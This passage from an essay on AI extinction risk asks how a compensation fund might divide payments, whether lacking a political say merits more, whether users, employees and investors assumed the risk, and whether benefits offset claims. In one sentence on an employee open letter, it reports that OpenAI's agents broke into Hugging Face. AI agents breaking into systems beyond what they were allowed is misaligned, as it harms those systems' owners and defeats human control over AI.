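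The fund could set the floor less arbitrarily by basing it on the danger that everyone shares. When the claims are 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300, extinction risk accounts for 3,000 of the total of 3,600, or five sixths. The fund could divide five sixths of its 200 equally, which gives everyone 55.6, and divide the other 33.3 in proportion to the pandemic claims of 100, 200 and 300. The payments would be 61.1, 66.7 and 72.2, the same as under the proportional rule. That rule already pays everyone equally for a shared danger, so a floor of this size takes nothing away from people in greater danger.

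Splitting the fund this way doesn't change the totals, but it lets the fund pay the floor at once, because the floor requires no comparison between people. Only the last sixth has to wait while governments argue about death rates. If they never agree, or the estimates turn out to be worthless, the fund can keep that sixth for people injured in a disaster.

With $61 per head, the floor in the two-country example would be about $54. The supplement would be roughly 50 cents in the safer country and $13.50 in the more dangerous one, so it would make sense to add 50 cents to the floor in both countries and pay a supplement only in the more dangerous one. If the risk of extinction is only 0.38%, the floor drops to about $45 and the supplements rise to about $1 and $30. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely therefore has reason to want a smaller floor, while agreeing with everyone else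 about how to calculate it.

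## Having no say as a reason for a larger share

The division rules in the last section treat two people in equal danger alike. Suppose one is an American adult, who can vote for politicians who promise to regulate AI companies, write to a senator or go to court. The other is the girl in Azerbaijan, who can do none of these things. Bostrom and colleagues would give both a share. A more demanding argument is that the girl should get more, because the company has wronged her both by putting her in danger and by shutting her out of the decision, while it has wronged the American only by putting him in danger.

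### Consent, representation and information

A person can lack a say because nobody asked for her consent, nobody representing her took part in the decision, or nobody told her about the danger. It helps to keep these separate. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* does so, treating knowing about a risk, accepting it voluntarily and being compensated for it as separate considerations.

Lack of consent can't explain why the girl should get more than the American, because AI companies didn't ask for his consent either. At most it gives both of them a stronger claim than someone who chose to work for an AI company.

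A journalist in Baku who reads about AI every day knows more about it than the girl does, but can do no more about American companies than she can. Knowing about a danger helps people protect themselves or object to it, but nobody can protect themselves against extinction. If a company hides its test results, it also weakens the American's say, because he can't vote sensibly on a danger he doesn't know about.

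The argument for a larger share therefore depends mainly on whether people like the girl should have had a say.

### Who should have had a say

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can't control.

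The philosopher Robert Goodin defended the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), and accepted its apparent implication that the electorate should include the whole world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, agrees that this is the only coherent reading, but argues that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. This problem is serious for most decisions, but less serious for superintelligence, which would affect everybody on any reading of the principle.

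The critique also points out that if people have a right to take part because of their interests, it isn't obvious that their rights should be equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, accept this and propose that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision. Suppose 100 people vote on a factory that would benefit 60 of them by $1,000 each and cost the other 40 $3,000 each. An ordinary majority approves it. If each person instead gets one vote per $1,000 at stake, the factory is rejected by 120 votes to 60, and the group avoids a net loss of $60,000. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result, in which the weights can also favour people who are badly off.

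One argument for holding a vote is that knowing people's stakes is not enough to pick the best option. Stakes show how much a decision matters to someone, but not which option she prefers. With superintelligence, for example, a girl's life is at stake, but she might still accept some risk in return for better medicine.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat equal votes as the right rule when stakes are roughly equal. If the danger is extinction, that means one vote for each adult on earth. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes a more direct case for equal votes, Niko Kolodny's view that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal one. The paper itself argues that unequal votes are compatible with equal status if the stakes differ. Americans now have some influence over American companies and Azerbaijanis have none, which is hard to defend on either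 Kolodny's view or Brighouse and Fleurbaey's.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from a right not to be put at risk and asks when others may override it. If a greater benefit to anyone were enough to override it, a company could endanger the girl to enrich strangers. If the benefit had to go to her, the paralysis problem would return, since other people's driving rarely helps her. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you, and I may put up with a factory whose products I don't use if someone elsewhere puts up with one that supplies me.

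Such a system could still be unfair. In Hansson's example, a protected upper class gets most of the benefits while a lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He concludes that a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system that works to the advantage of the person who bears it. His later book, *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), adds a condition of equal influence, under which each person should have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify the risk. A vote or a representative would meet this condition, but a veto for everyone would not, because it would block the benefits too.

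Paying the girl can help meet the fairness condition, because it gives her a larger share of the benefits, but it does not help meet the influence condition.

*Defining the demos* rejects the all-affected principle. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have votes, and many beings with interests at stake aren't agents. It proposes limiting what voters may do to outsiders instead of giving outsiders a vote, just as one person's freedom doesn't include a freedom to injure others. Americans could then govern themselves without consulting Azerbaijanis but could not license a company to endanger them. On this view, the girl's lack of a vote would add nothing to her complaint about the danger.

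This doesn't settle the matter, because the limit is unclear. On Steigleder's account, people may impose risks when they have sufficient reason, but experts disagree about both the size of the AI risk and the value of the benefits, so someone has to judge whether the reasons are sufficient. The girl can reasonably complain if only the people who expect to profit, and the voters who live near them, make that judgment.

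### Who has a say now

In 2024, a UN advisory body checked which countries took part in seven non-UN international initiatives on AI governance. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

Participation has since become much wider. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that it drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that the Dialogue for the first time "gives every country a seat at the table" (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). In its announcement, the UN concedes that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had "the least say" until now, and claims that the Dialogue corrects this (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue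 opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026).

That claim is too strong, because the Dialogue is a place to talk and can't order a company to stop training a model. A co-chair said in a UN interview republished by allAfrica (2026) that the leading developers are concentrated in two countries, so almost all the seats belong to states with no authority over them. EJIL: Talk! found that the participants' statements contained very little about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology.

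Governments also don't necessarily want what their people want. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (broadly, help with developing and using AI) first, while EIN Presswire reports that most other groups put safety first. The people who sent submissions chose to do so and aren't a representative sample of the world's population, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a state's seat gives its citizens a say.

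The UN has also set up a scientific panel of 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and independent of governments and companies. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel could reduce the lack of information, but it doesn't give anyone a vote.

Even Americans have never voted on whether to build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. This suggests that voting in general elections has given Americans little control over the decision, though it doesn't show that most of them want a permanent ban, because the 64% combines two answers.

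### What one vote among 200 million is worth

Suppose the United States held a referendum on whether to remove a 1% risk of extinction, with 200 million people voting and every yes share between 40% and 60% equally likely. The number of yes votes could be anywhere from 80 million to 120 million, so a single vote would have about a 1 in 40 million chance of deciding the outcome. To someone who values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, that chance is worth a quarter of a cent.

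If five billion people took part in a referendum with the same polls, the vote would be worth a hundredth of a cent. *On the democratic weights of nations* (2017) describes a model with the same pattern, in which the influence a citizen gains by taking part is inversely proportional to the size of her constituency.

A deciding vote would matter far more to the world than to the person who cast it. If removing the risk is worth $820 trillion to everyone together, a 1 in 40 million chance of removing it is worth about $20 million. That is a good reason to vote carefully, but the girl can't claim the $20 million as her own loss, because almost all of that value goes to other people.

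The difference between one vote and none looks larger if we consider groups. Two hundred million American voters can together elect a government that regulates AI companies, and can try again at the next election, but the citizens of Azerbaijan couldn't do this even if they all voted the same way. An American who is outvoted has also had the same chance as anyone else to persuade the others, whereas the views of a girl in Azerbaijan don't count even if everyone in her country shares them. If a vote matters because it gives people equal status, she lacks something important, even though it's worth almost nothing in money.

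This does little to help a fund set payments. Equal status doesn't vary with danger, so everyone without a say should get the same supplement for lacking it. Suppose only Americans have a say, and a fund with $61 per person doubles the weight of everyone else's claim. Since about 96% of people live outside the United States, they would get roughly $62 each and Americans would get $31. Doubling the girl's claim gets her about a dollar more, and the main effect is to halve the payment to Americans who were never asked about superintelligence either.

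### Whether money is the right remedy

In Carey v. Piphus (1978), the US Supreme Court considered what damages two pupils could recover after Chicago schools suspended them without a proper hearing. The Court held that if the schools would have suspended them anyway, the pupils could not recover damages for the suspensions. They could recover damages for distress caused by the lack of a hearing, if they could prove it. Otherwise they would receive nominal damages of at most one dollar.

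In Memphis v. Stachura (1986), a school board had suspended a teacher after complaints about his lessons on human reproduction. The Supreme Court held that a jury could not compensate him for the abstract importance of his constitutional rights. It distinguished older cases that had compensated voters whom officials unlawfully turned away, explaining that those awards paid for a particular loss, the chance to vote in a particular election.

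The reasoning in Carey carries over to AI even though the law doesn't. If developers would have gone ahead even if the girl had had a say, she would face the same danger either way, so her exclusion did her no further harm. A nominal dollar each for everyone outside the United States would use less than 2% of the $488 billion in the sample windfall payment. If a world vote would have stopped the project, her exclusion harmed her a great deal, but that harm is the danger itself, which the fund already counts, so a second payment of the same size would compensate her twice for one loss.

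This leaves out the loss of a chance to bargain. People with a say might have allowed the project on better terms, such as stricter tests or a guaranteed share of the profits. If American voters get an annual dividend from AI companies and nobody else does, part of what the girl lost is the dividend she could have bargained for. That loss could be much more than a dollar, but it would be hard to calculate because nobody knows what a fair negotiation would have produced.

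Another worry is that companies could pay people instead of consulting them. A company that owes an extra dollar to everyone it ignores can budget for this and go on ignoring them. Railton's objection to overriding people's wills for a price also applies here. If the supplement were large, companies could avoid it by running a worldwide online survey and ignoring the answers.

An alternative to larger payments is to spend the money on giving people a say. Spending one percent of the sample fund this way, about $4.9 billion, would lower each payment by only 61 cents. It could pay for technical advisers to small countries' delegations, for translation, or for assemblies of randomly selected citizens from every region. These measures would satisfy Hansson's condition of influence only if the states that regulate AI developers agreed to act on what these people decided. But an assembly with real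 power over future projects would be worth more to the girl than 61 cents.

Giving her a say in future decisions can't undo her exclusion from past ones, though. Companies have already trained and released many systems without asking her, and some people who had no say have since died. Hayenhjelm's account of repair suggests a modest payment for this past exclusion, if companies also stop excluding people.

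### Children and people under authoritarian rule

Children in every country, including the United States, lack a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that a child's share of power should not disappear but pass to trustees who are likely to take proper account of the child's interests. For the main political questions, they would spread this power over the whole electorate instead of giving parents extra votes, because parents have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. They say the case for letting the whole electorate represent people who are not yet born is even stronger.

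If the electorate is a good trustee for children, an American child has a say through American adults and needs no supplement. But adults may be poor trustees on this question, because older people have more reason than children to rush superintelligence for the medical advances it could bring. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also defend voting ages partly because waiting a few years for a right does a child less harm than getting it too early. This is true of most decisions, since she can later vote to change them, but not of a decision that leads to extinction.

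These are reasons to give children better trustees, such as a body legally required to represent them when governments license dangerous systems. They are weaker reasons to pay children more, since equal annual payments would already give them more over a lifetime.

The girl in Azerbaijan is in a worse position than an American child because the adults around her can't vote for the government that regulates American companies. They also have little control over their own government, which the Aliyev family has led since 1993, so a seat for Azerbaijan at the UN may give her no say. A farmer in China lives in one of the two countries that lead in AI, but he can't vote out the officials who decide how much risk its developers may take.

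An American company can owe the girl something for her lack of a say even if her own government is also to blame. The company can't give her free elections, but even without them it could have published its safety tests in her language or supported an international assembly that included people like her. If her government blocked these efforts, the company would have a good answer to the complaint that it ignored her, but it would still owe her for the danger.

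In China, the state helps decide on the risk and also denies people a vote on it, so its responsibility is much clearer. But if a fund paid the government an extra dollar for each citizen without a vote, the government would lose that income by holding free elections, so the supplement would have to go directly to the people.

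## Users, employees and investors who took the risk willingly

The girl in Azerbaijan did nothing to bring about superintelligence. Other people pay for AI companies' products, work for the companies or buy their shares. An AI company might argue that these people knew the risks and have no grounds for complaint.

Users, employees and investors who willingly took on AI risk could lose some or all of their own claim to compensation, or could owe compensation to others. Suppose a passenger urges a driver to speed, and the car hits a cyclist and the passenger breaks her arm. Whether she can sue the driver for her injury is a separate question from whether she owes the cyclist anything.

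### Voluntary assumption of risk

Lawyers call the company's argument voluntary assumption of risk. Under *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), part of an influential summary of American law, someone who voluntarily accepts a risk from another person's negligent or reckless conduct cannot get compensation for the harm. People can accept a risk explicitly, such as by signing a waiver, or through their behaviour, as spectators at a baseball game accept that a ball may hit them.

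The defence depends on what the injured person actually knew, not on what they should have known. In one of the Restatement's examples, A recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place. B knows the danger and comes closer to enjoy the show. C doesn't notice the danger, although a careful person would have. A stray rocket injures both, and only C can recover.

To have accepted a risk, a person must have known about the specific risk that injured her, as Simons (2002) explains in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*. In Murphy v. Steeplechase (1929), a man broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a Coney Island ride with a moving belt that made people fall over. He had seen others fall and joined in anyway, so on one reading of the case he lost because he had accepted the risk. He would not have accepted the danger of falling onto negligently thin padding if he hadn't known about it.

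Finally, the choice must be free, though early courts hardly enforced this condition. In Lamson v. American Ax (1900), a worker complained that the hatchet racks were dangerous, and his employer told him to use them or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and the court held that he had accepted the risk. Workers' compensation statutes have since removed this defence for most injuries at work.

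Simons thinks the traditional defence still denies compensation to too many people. He finds it most plausible in cases of "full preference", where the victim prefers the dangerous option to a safer one the defendant could have offered, as when a passenger urges the driver to speed. He would also consider keeping it when the victim asks for help the defendant could have refused, as when a stranded motorist asks a drunk driver for a lift.

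The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, rejected the separate defence in 2000. It favours comparing the fault of both sides, so that a careless victim gets less money instead of none. Both approaches affect only the victim's own claim and don't make her liable to anyone else.

### When a choice counts against someone

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that having the chance to choose often matters more than actually choosing. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon, 2013), a gym that is closing tells its members to collect their belongings by 1 April. One member means to go but forgets. He never decided to give up his tennis racquet, but the gym may still give it to charity.

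Scanlon argues that people have reason to want outcomes to depend on their choices, partly because this helps them avoid bad outcomes. Someone who had a good enough opportunity to avoid a loss has less reason to complain about it. The opportunity was good enough if it gave her as much protection as she could reasonably ask for.

Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* adapts another of Scanlon's examples, in which officials must remove hazardous material from a town. Anyone who stays indoors that day will be safe. Under one policy, the warning reaches everyone, but one resident is so curious that she goes to look and suffers permanent lung damage. Under the other, a more vivid warning keeps her at home but doesn't reach a man who takes his daily walk and suffers the same injury. Voorhoeve expects most people to think it more important to protect the man, because he would have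 no chance to protect himself.

Scanlon can say that warnings generally help people, so the woman was in a good enough position. Voorhoeve objects that the warning did nothing for her. He would instead consider which outcomes her options allow and how well placed she is to reach the good ones. On both accounts, the warning matters because staying indoors protects people, and nothing comparable would protect them from extinction.

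A choice can also fail to be voluntary because the alternatives are too bad. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti argues that a person can be free to choose without choosing voluntarily. As Colburn explains her test in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard such as well-being. Suppose Daisy wants to leave a city surrounded by desert but would die on the way. She is free to go because nobody is stopping her, yet she does not stay voluntarily. Colburn adds that people need to know their options. A bank manager who opens the safe because she believes a robber's gun is loaded does not act voluntarily, even if the gun is empty.

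De Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that this test can count someone as forced although nobody forces her. This is a good objection if we want to blame somebody for Daisy's situation. It is less relevant when a company claims that someone gave up her right to compensation, because she may have gone along with a danger only because she had no better option, whoever is to blame for that.

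### Users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Some follow the debate about extinction closely, while others know only that the chatbot is useful.

Users, employees and investors may all have clicked "Agree" at some point. Scanlon imagines clicking it without reading the terms and then wondering whether he has promised Bill Gates half his income. He thinks he needn't worry, because he could not reasonably have understood that he was agreeing to this. When the stakes are very high, protecting people well enough may require that they keep a right unless they give it up explicitly and deliberately. A term of service waiving compensation for a risk of extinction would be at least as surprising as the promise to Gates. Simons notes that courts are also less willing to enforce waivers that excuse reckless conduct.

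Many users, such as people who use it to plan holidays, could easily do without the product, but others may have little choice. In AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, Amazon employees complain that the company is "forcing us to use AI" and list "work with it or be replaced" among the slogans they hear. By Olsaretti's test, someone who would lose her only income by refusing to use AI does not use it voluntarily.

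Knowledge and free choice matter most for risks that come from the product itself. If a user lets an AI agent control her computer, turns off the setting that makes it ask permission, and loses her files, she has accepted a danger she could have avoided. But she can't avoid extinction by giving up chatbots. About seven billion people don't use OpenAI's products in a given week, and they face the same risk. Using the product therefore doesn't mean accepting that risk, however well informed the user is.

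Users may add slightly to the risk, because their subscriptions pay for development and their numbers attract investors. Suppose users are jointly responsible, in equal shares, for a tenth of a 1% risk of extinction. Each user then adds less than one in a trillion to her own chance of death. At $10 million a life, that added risk is worth less than a thousandth of a cent, so a fund has no reason to reduce her $100,000 claim because of it. However, she adds the same risk to everyone else, which comes to about $68,000 across 8.2 billion people.

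The figure of one tenth is made up, and free users may cost the company more than they bring in. Even so, the calculation shows that a contribution too small to affect someone's own claim could still create a large debt to others. The company should owe most of that debt because it decides what to build with the money and how carefully to test it. If it has to pay, it will probably recover some of the cost through higher prices. A fund that also reduced users' compensation would charge them twice.

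### Employees

Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will soon have fortunes of tens of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. Competition for rare skills is a more likely reason for this high pay than the risk of extinction. Employers need to pay extra for a danger only if workers can avoid it by going elsewhere. An engineer who turns down an AI company is in as much danger of extinction as one who joins, so the company doesn't have to pay her for that risk. The money might still count as a benefit that reduces what she is owed, but it doesn't show that she accepted it in exchange for giving up her claim.

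Employees who build and test the systems know more than outsiders about what can go wrong. On 28 July 2026, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the letter's call for an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

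A company could use the letter as evidence that the signatories knew about the danger and stayed. The court in Lamson reasoned similarly about the worker who had complained about the racks. But he could have avoided the hatchets by quitting, and resigning from an AI company doesn't protect anyone from extinction. The signatories don't fully prefer the risk in Simons's sense either, since they want a slower option to be available. An employee who urges the company to go faster despite the danger is much more like the passenger who tells the driver to speed.

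The letter isn't strong evidence of dissent, though, because it asks for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman himself said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. OpenAI's staff could therefore sign the letter without opposing their employer, and signing it doesn't excuse anyone for work that endangers other people.

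Employees' debts to others should depend on how much they influence the project and how easily they could leave. A chief scientist, unlike a cafeteria cook, helps decide which systems to train. A leading researcher can probably find another well-paid job, but someone whose visa depends on the company may have no acceptable alternative. The law usually makes employers pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, which avoids assessing each employee separately. Employees who own shares still bear part of the cost, because their shares are worth less if the company has to pay.

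### An engineer who stays to make the system safer

Suppose an engineer believes her company is reckless. She has other job offers, so she would not suffer by leaving. She stays because her replacement would test the company's systems less carefully, and she thinks it would therefore be wrong to go.

Colburn discusses a similar problem, in which a strong swimmer sees a baby drowning in a pond and has no morally acceptable alternative to jumping in. If moral reasons counted under Olsaretti's test, the swimmer would not act voluntarily, and he might even deserve compensation for his ruined watch. Colburn thinks this is a mistake, and that only the prospect of serious harm to oneself, or to people whose well-being one treats as one's own, can make a choice non-voluntary. Olsaretti replies, in a paper also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, that the moral character of the options can matter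 too.

The engineer still has a claim to compensation whichever of them is right. Even if she stays voluntarily, she stays to reduce the danger, and leaving would not protect her from it.

It is harder to say whether she owes anything to others. She argues that someone else would do her job worse. If that's true, it's a better excuse than saying that someone else would do the same job, which doesn't excuse her any more than it excuses a company to say that a rival would build the same system. But suppose her tests make each system 10% less likely to cause a disaster, and the company is so reassured that it releases 20% more systems. The total risk then rises by about 8%. She may find this hard to notice, especially if she owns shares that gain value with each release.

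An employee whose work actually makes the world safer owes nothing for that work. But her shares give her part of the profit from the whole project, including the parts she thinks are reckless, so they should lose value when the company pays compensation, however good her motives are.

### Investors

Someone who buys shares in an AI company because she expects it to win the race has made a deliberate choice, and she can often reverse it by selling. Selling would not make her any safer from AI, so owning the shares doesn't cancel her claim to compensation for that danger. But she profits from endangering other people, which is a good reason for her to help pay their compensation.

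Many shareholders never chose to invest in AI. As Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, people can own shares in AI companies through pension funds and index funds. An index fund typically buys every company on a list, so a teacher's pension may include several AI developers without her knowing. If her pension plan lets her switch to another fund and tells her so, we might say, following Scanlon, that she had a choice. But switching would change only her profits. She also has almost no control over the companies, because fund managers usually cast the shareholder votes. Bostrom cites research finding that three large managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500.

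If the companies pay the compensation, nobody has to find out which investors chose AI deliberately. Suppose the payments reduce the value of AI shares by a fifth. A teacher with a $50,000 pension, 5% of it in AI companies, loses $500. That loss reflects the size of her stake and isn't a punishment for investing in AI, which she never chose to do. Someone with $1 million in those companies loses $200,000. Both can still receive the ordinary payment for being exposed to the risk. If that payment is $61, the teacher is $439 worse off overall.

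### Whether buying shares would make people willing risk-takers

Bostrom proposes opening up investment much further. Under open global investment, corporations would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. In one illustration, anybody can buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes may be restricted to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI.

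Bostrom wants the model to rely on established property rights, spread ownership and reduce rivalry between states. He presents it as an option to compare with others, and says in a note to the August 2025 version that he does not have a very high level of conviction in it. He does not say that it would settle anyone's claim to compensation. But a company might argue that once everyone can buy shares, people who buy them have accepted the risk and people who do not have turned down their part of the gains.

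Buying shares in AI companies does not show that someone accepts the gamble. A translator who expects AI to take her job might buy them as insurance and still wish that nobody would build AGI. The chance to buy shares is also worth little as compensation, because she pays roughly what they are worth. If they later make her rich, it is because she invested her own savings and took the risk that the shares would fall.

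The argument is even weaker against people who don't buy. In a case that Hyams (2019) discusses in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, people may go blind or insane from an illness, and the only insurance is unreasonably expensive or covers only part of the loss. It seems wrong to make those who fall ill bear the whole loss because they could have insured themselves. Many philosophers conclude that a risky choice weakens a person's claim only if her options were reasonable. Hyams examines three possible justifications for this condition and argues that they all fail, so for now it may rest mainly on intuition. The girl in Azerbaijan doesn't need the condition, because being too poor to buy shares is not a risky choice.

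Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. He puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for shares worldwide, and at about 0.96 if the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake. This is a reason to prefer open investment to an American monopoly, but it doesn't make open investment a fair way to compensate people for risk. Suppose one person has $10 million and another has $100, each invests a tenth of it, and the shares rise fiftyfold. The first ends up with $50 million in shares and the second with $500, although both faced the same chance of extinction.

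Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. Azerbaijan's state oil fund might do this for the girl. She could then benefit if all goes well, but her country would be paying for what the developers owe her, and she still would not have agreed to the risk.

If a company gave every person on earth an equal share of its stock, a cash payment of $61 each would be pointless, because each person would also lose $61 as an owner. The shares would be the compensation, and their value would rise with the company's gains. But people who receive shares without asking for them have not accepted a risk any more than people who receive cash have.

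Open global investment could also make a compensation fund harder to finance. Bostrom wants governments to reassure investors by promising not to impose confiscatory or specially punitive taxes on AGI companies. He expects ordinary taxes on their profits to pay for public services or payouts in many countries, but a large levy to compensate people for risk might look like a broken promise. A company could avoid this dispute by committing to the payments before it sells shares, as under the Windfall Clause. Investors would know about the obligation when they bought, and the share price would reflect it.

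## Whether benefits already received reduce a claim

An AI company could argue that it owes a claimant less compensation because she has already benefited from AI. Lawyers call such a deduction a set-off. Suppose a student used a chatbot to improve her English and found a better job as a result. If compensation should only return her to her baseline, and she is already above it because of AI, the company seems to owe her less, or nothing.

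Suppose AI development has exposed someone to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, a harm of $1,000 if we value a life at $10 million. If AI has brought her $300 of benefits, she is $700 below her baseline, so the company owes her $700. If AI has brought her $1,500 of benefits, she is $500 above her baseline and the company owes her nothing.

Nobody would say that she owes the company $500 in the second case. A defender of set-off therefore has to explain why benefits can cancel what the company owes her without ever making her owe the company money.

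### Benefits nobody asked for

In chapter 5 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that people can't create debts by handing out benefits and then demanding payment. In his example, a group of neighbours sets up a public address system, and each spends a day running it with music and stories. One man has enjoyed listening from his window but never agreed to the scheme. Nozick thinks he doesn't have to give up a day when his turn comes.

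This rule also has a practical justification. *Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) describes a painter who paints a house without asking and then sues the owner. The market price of the job is $500, but it may be worth only $100 to the owner, and no court can reliably find that out. If courts refuse to make the owner pay, a painter who wants to be paid has to ask first.

This explains why the student doesn't owe $500, but the company may still be able to count the other $1,000 against her claim. Under Nozick's own test, full compensation depends on her overall position, including any benefits of the act. On his view, unrequested benefits can reduce a claim to zero but not below it.

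### What courts deduct

Under section 920 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, American courts reduce damages for a benefit only if the wrongful act benefited the same interest that it harmed, and only to the extent that this is equitable. In one of the Restatement's examples, a surgeon who should only have examined a patient's ear performs a painful operation that spares the patient worse pain later. The court counts the pain he prevented against the pain he caused. In another, a man falsely accuses a seller of soft drinks of murder, and the seller's business grows. The extra sales don't reduce what the accuser owes for the damage to the seller's reputation.

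AI risk threatens the student's interest in staying alive. English lessons and a better job serve other interests, so under this rule her claim would stay at $1,000 even if they were worth $1,500 to her. An AI system that found her cancer early would help keep her alive, so a court might deduct its value from her claim.

Porat and Posner call the law here "a mess". Courts don't define an interest clearly, and it isn't obvious why the same-interest rule should matter if the purpose is to compensate people for their losses. They would ask whether the benefit came at someone else's expense. If the student got her job because AI improved her English, another applicant probably didn't get it. If the company deducted her extra pay from what it owed her but didn't compensate the other applicant, it would pay for less harm than it caused. Porat and Posner would also ignore benefits that the wrongful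 act didn't make more likely, such as a lucky change of career after an injury.

Help from third parties usually doesn't reduce a claim. Porat and Posner describe a negligent fire that destroyed a synagogue, after which donors gave $20 million to rebuild it. Under the general rule, the wrongdoer still owes the full amount, because the donors wanted to help the congregation and people would give less if their gifts only saved the wrongdoer money. By the same reasoning, if a charity supplies the girl's village with an AI tool for diagnosing illness, or if Azerbaijan's oil fund buys her some AI shares, the developers owe her as much as before.

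### Gold from the sky

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects many of the reductions that a simple comparison with the baseline would allow. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island but has no way to ask them. He drops gold cubes worth millions of dollars from a plane, taking care not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and admits he is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man still owes him compensation for the arm.

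Her reason is that an act can harm someone without making him worse off on balance. A harm puts a person in a bad condition, such as pain, disability or death, that cuts him off from the life he wants to lead. A pure benefit, such as extra wealth or pleasure, is a good that doesn't remove or prevent a harm. A rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm to pull her from a wreck, because this prevents a worse harm, but he may not break it without her consent to give her a pure benefit, however large.

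A critic can reply that almost anyone would accept a broken arm for millions of dollars, so it is hard to see what the man still lacks. But AI companies have a weaker defense than the rich man. He was giving his money away and couldn't ask permission, whereas they sell their products for profit and could ask some of the people they endanger. The benefits they have provided so far are also worth much less than a cube of gold.

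Shiffrin's view doesn't apply directly to the girl, because she has only been exposed to a risk. If risk isn't a harm, the developers haven't yet done anything to her like breaking an arm. But on Hayenhjelm's account, they may still have wronged her by exposing her to an excessive risk. Even if the benefits leave her no worse off, she can still complain that the developers had no right to risk her life.

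### When risks and advantages flow both ways

Reciprocity views are more favourable to the companies. George Fletcher, in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), argues that people who impose roughly equal risks on one another have no claim for the resulting injuries, unless one of them creates more than the usual danger. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally. A pilot also endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to him, so he owes them compensation if he crashes into them.

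Unlike set-off, this approach doesn't require adding up what each person has received. A driver who gains little from driving this year has no claim against other drivers, as long as the practice as a whole is fair. Hansson's system of exchanged risks works similarly and can include advantages as well as dangers.

The girl is in the position of the people under the plane, because she creates no danger for AI developers like the one they create for her. A defender of the companies could say that she benefits from a general practice of letting innovators take risks, which has given her electricity and vaccines. This is a fair point about ordinary innovation, but inventing vaccines did not put all of humanity at risk, so her acceptance of those benefits can't be a fair exchange for a danger so much larger.

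Reciprocity is a stronger argument between countries that are both building advanced AI. If American and Chinese developers endanger each other's populations equally, the two countries' claims against each other might cancel out. But that wouldn't settle the claims of their individual citizens, most of whom endanger nobody, or reduce the claims of people in other countries.

### What users have gained so far

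If a fund reduces a claim by the benefits already received, it should deduct only what the user gained beyond the price she paid, which economists call consumer surplus. Someone who pays $240 a year for a chatbot that is worth $540 a year to her has a surplus of $300. She has already paid for the other $240 of benefit, so deducting it would charge her for it twice.

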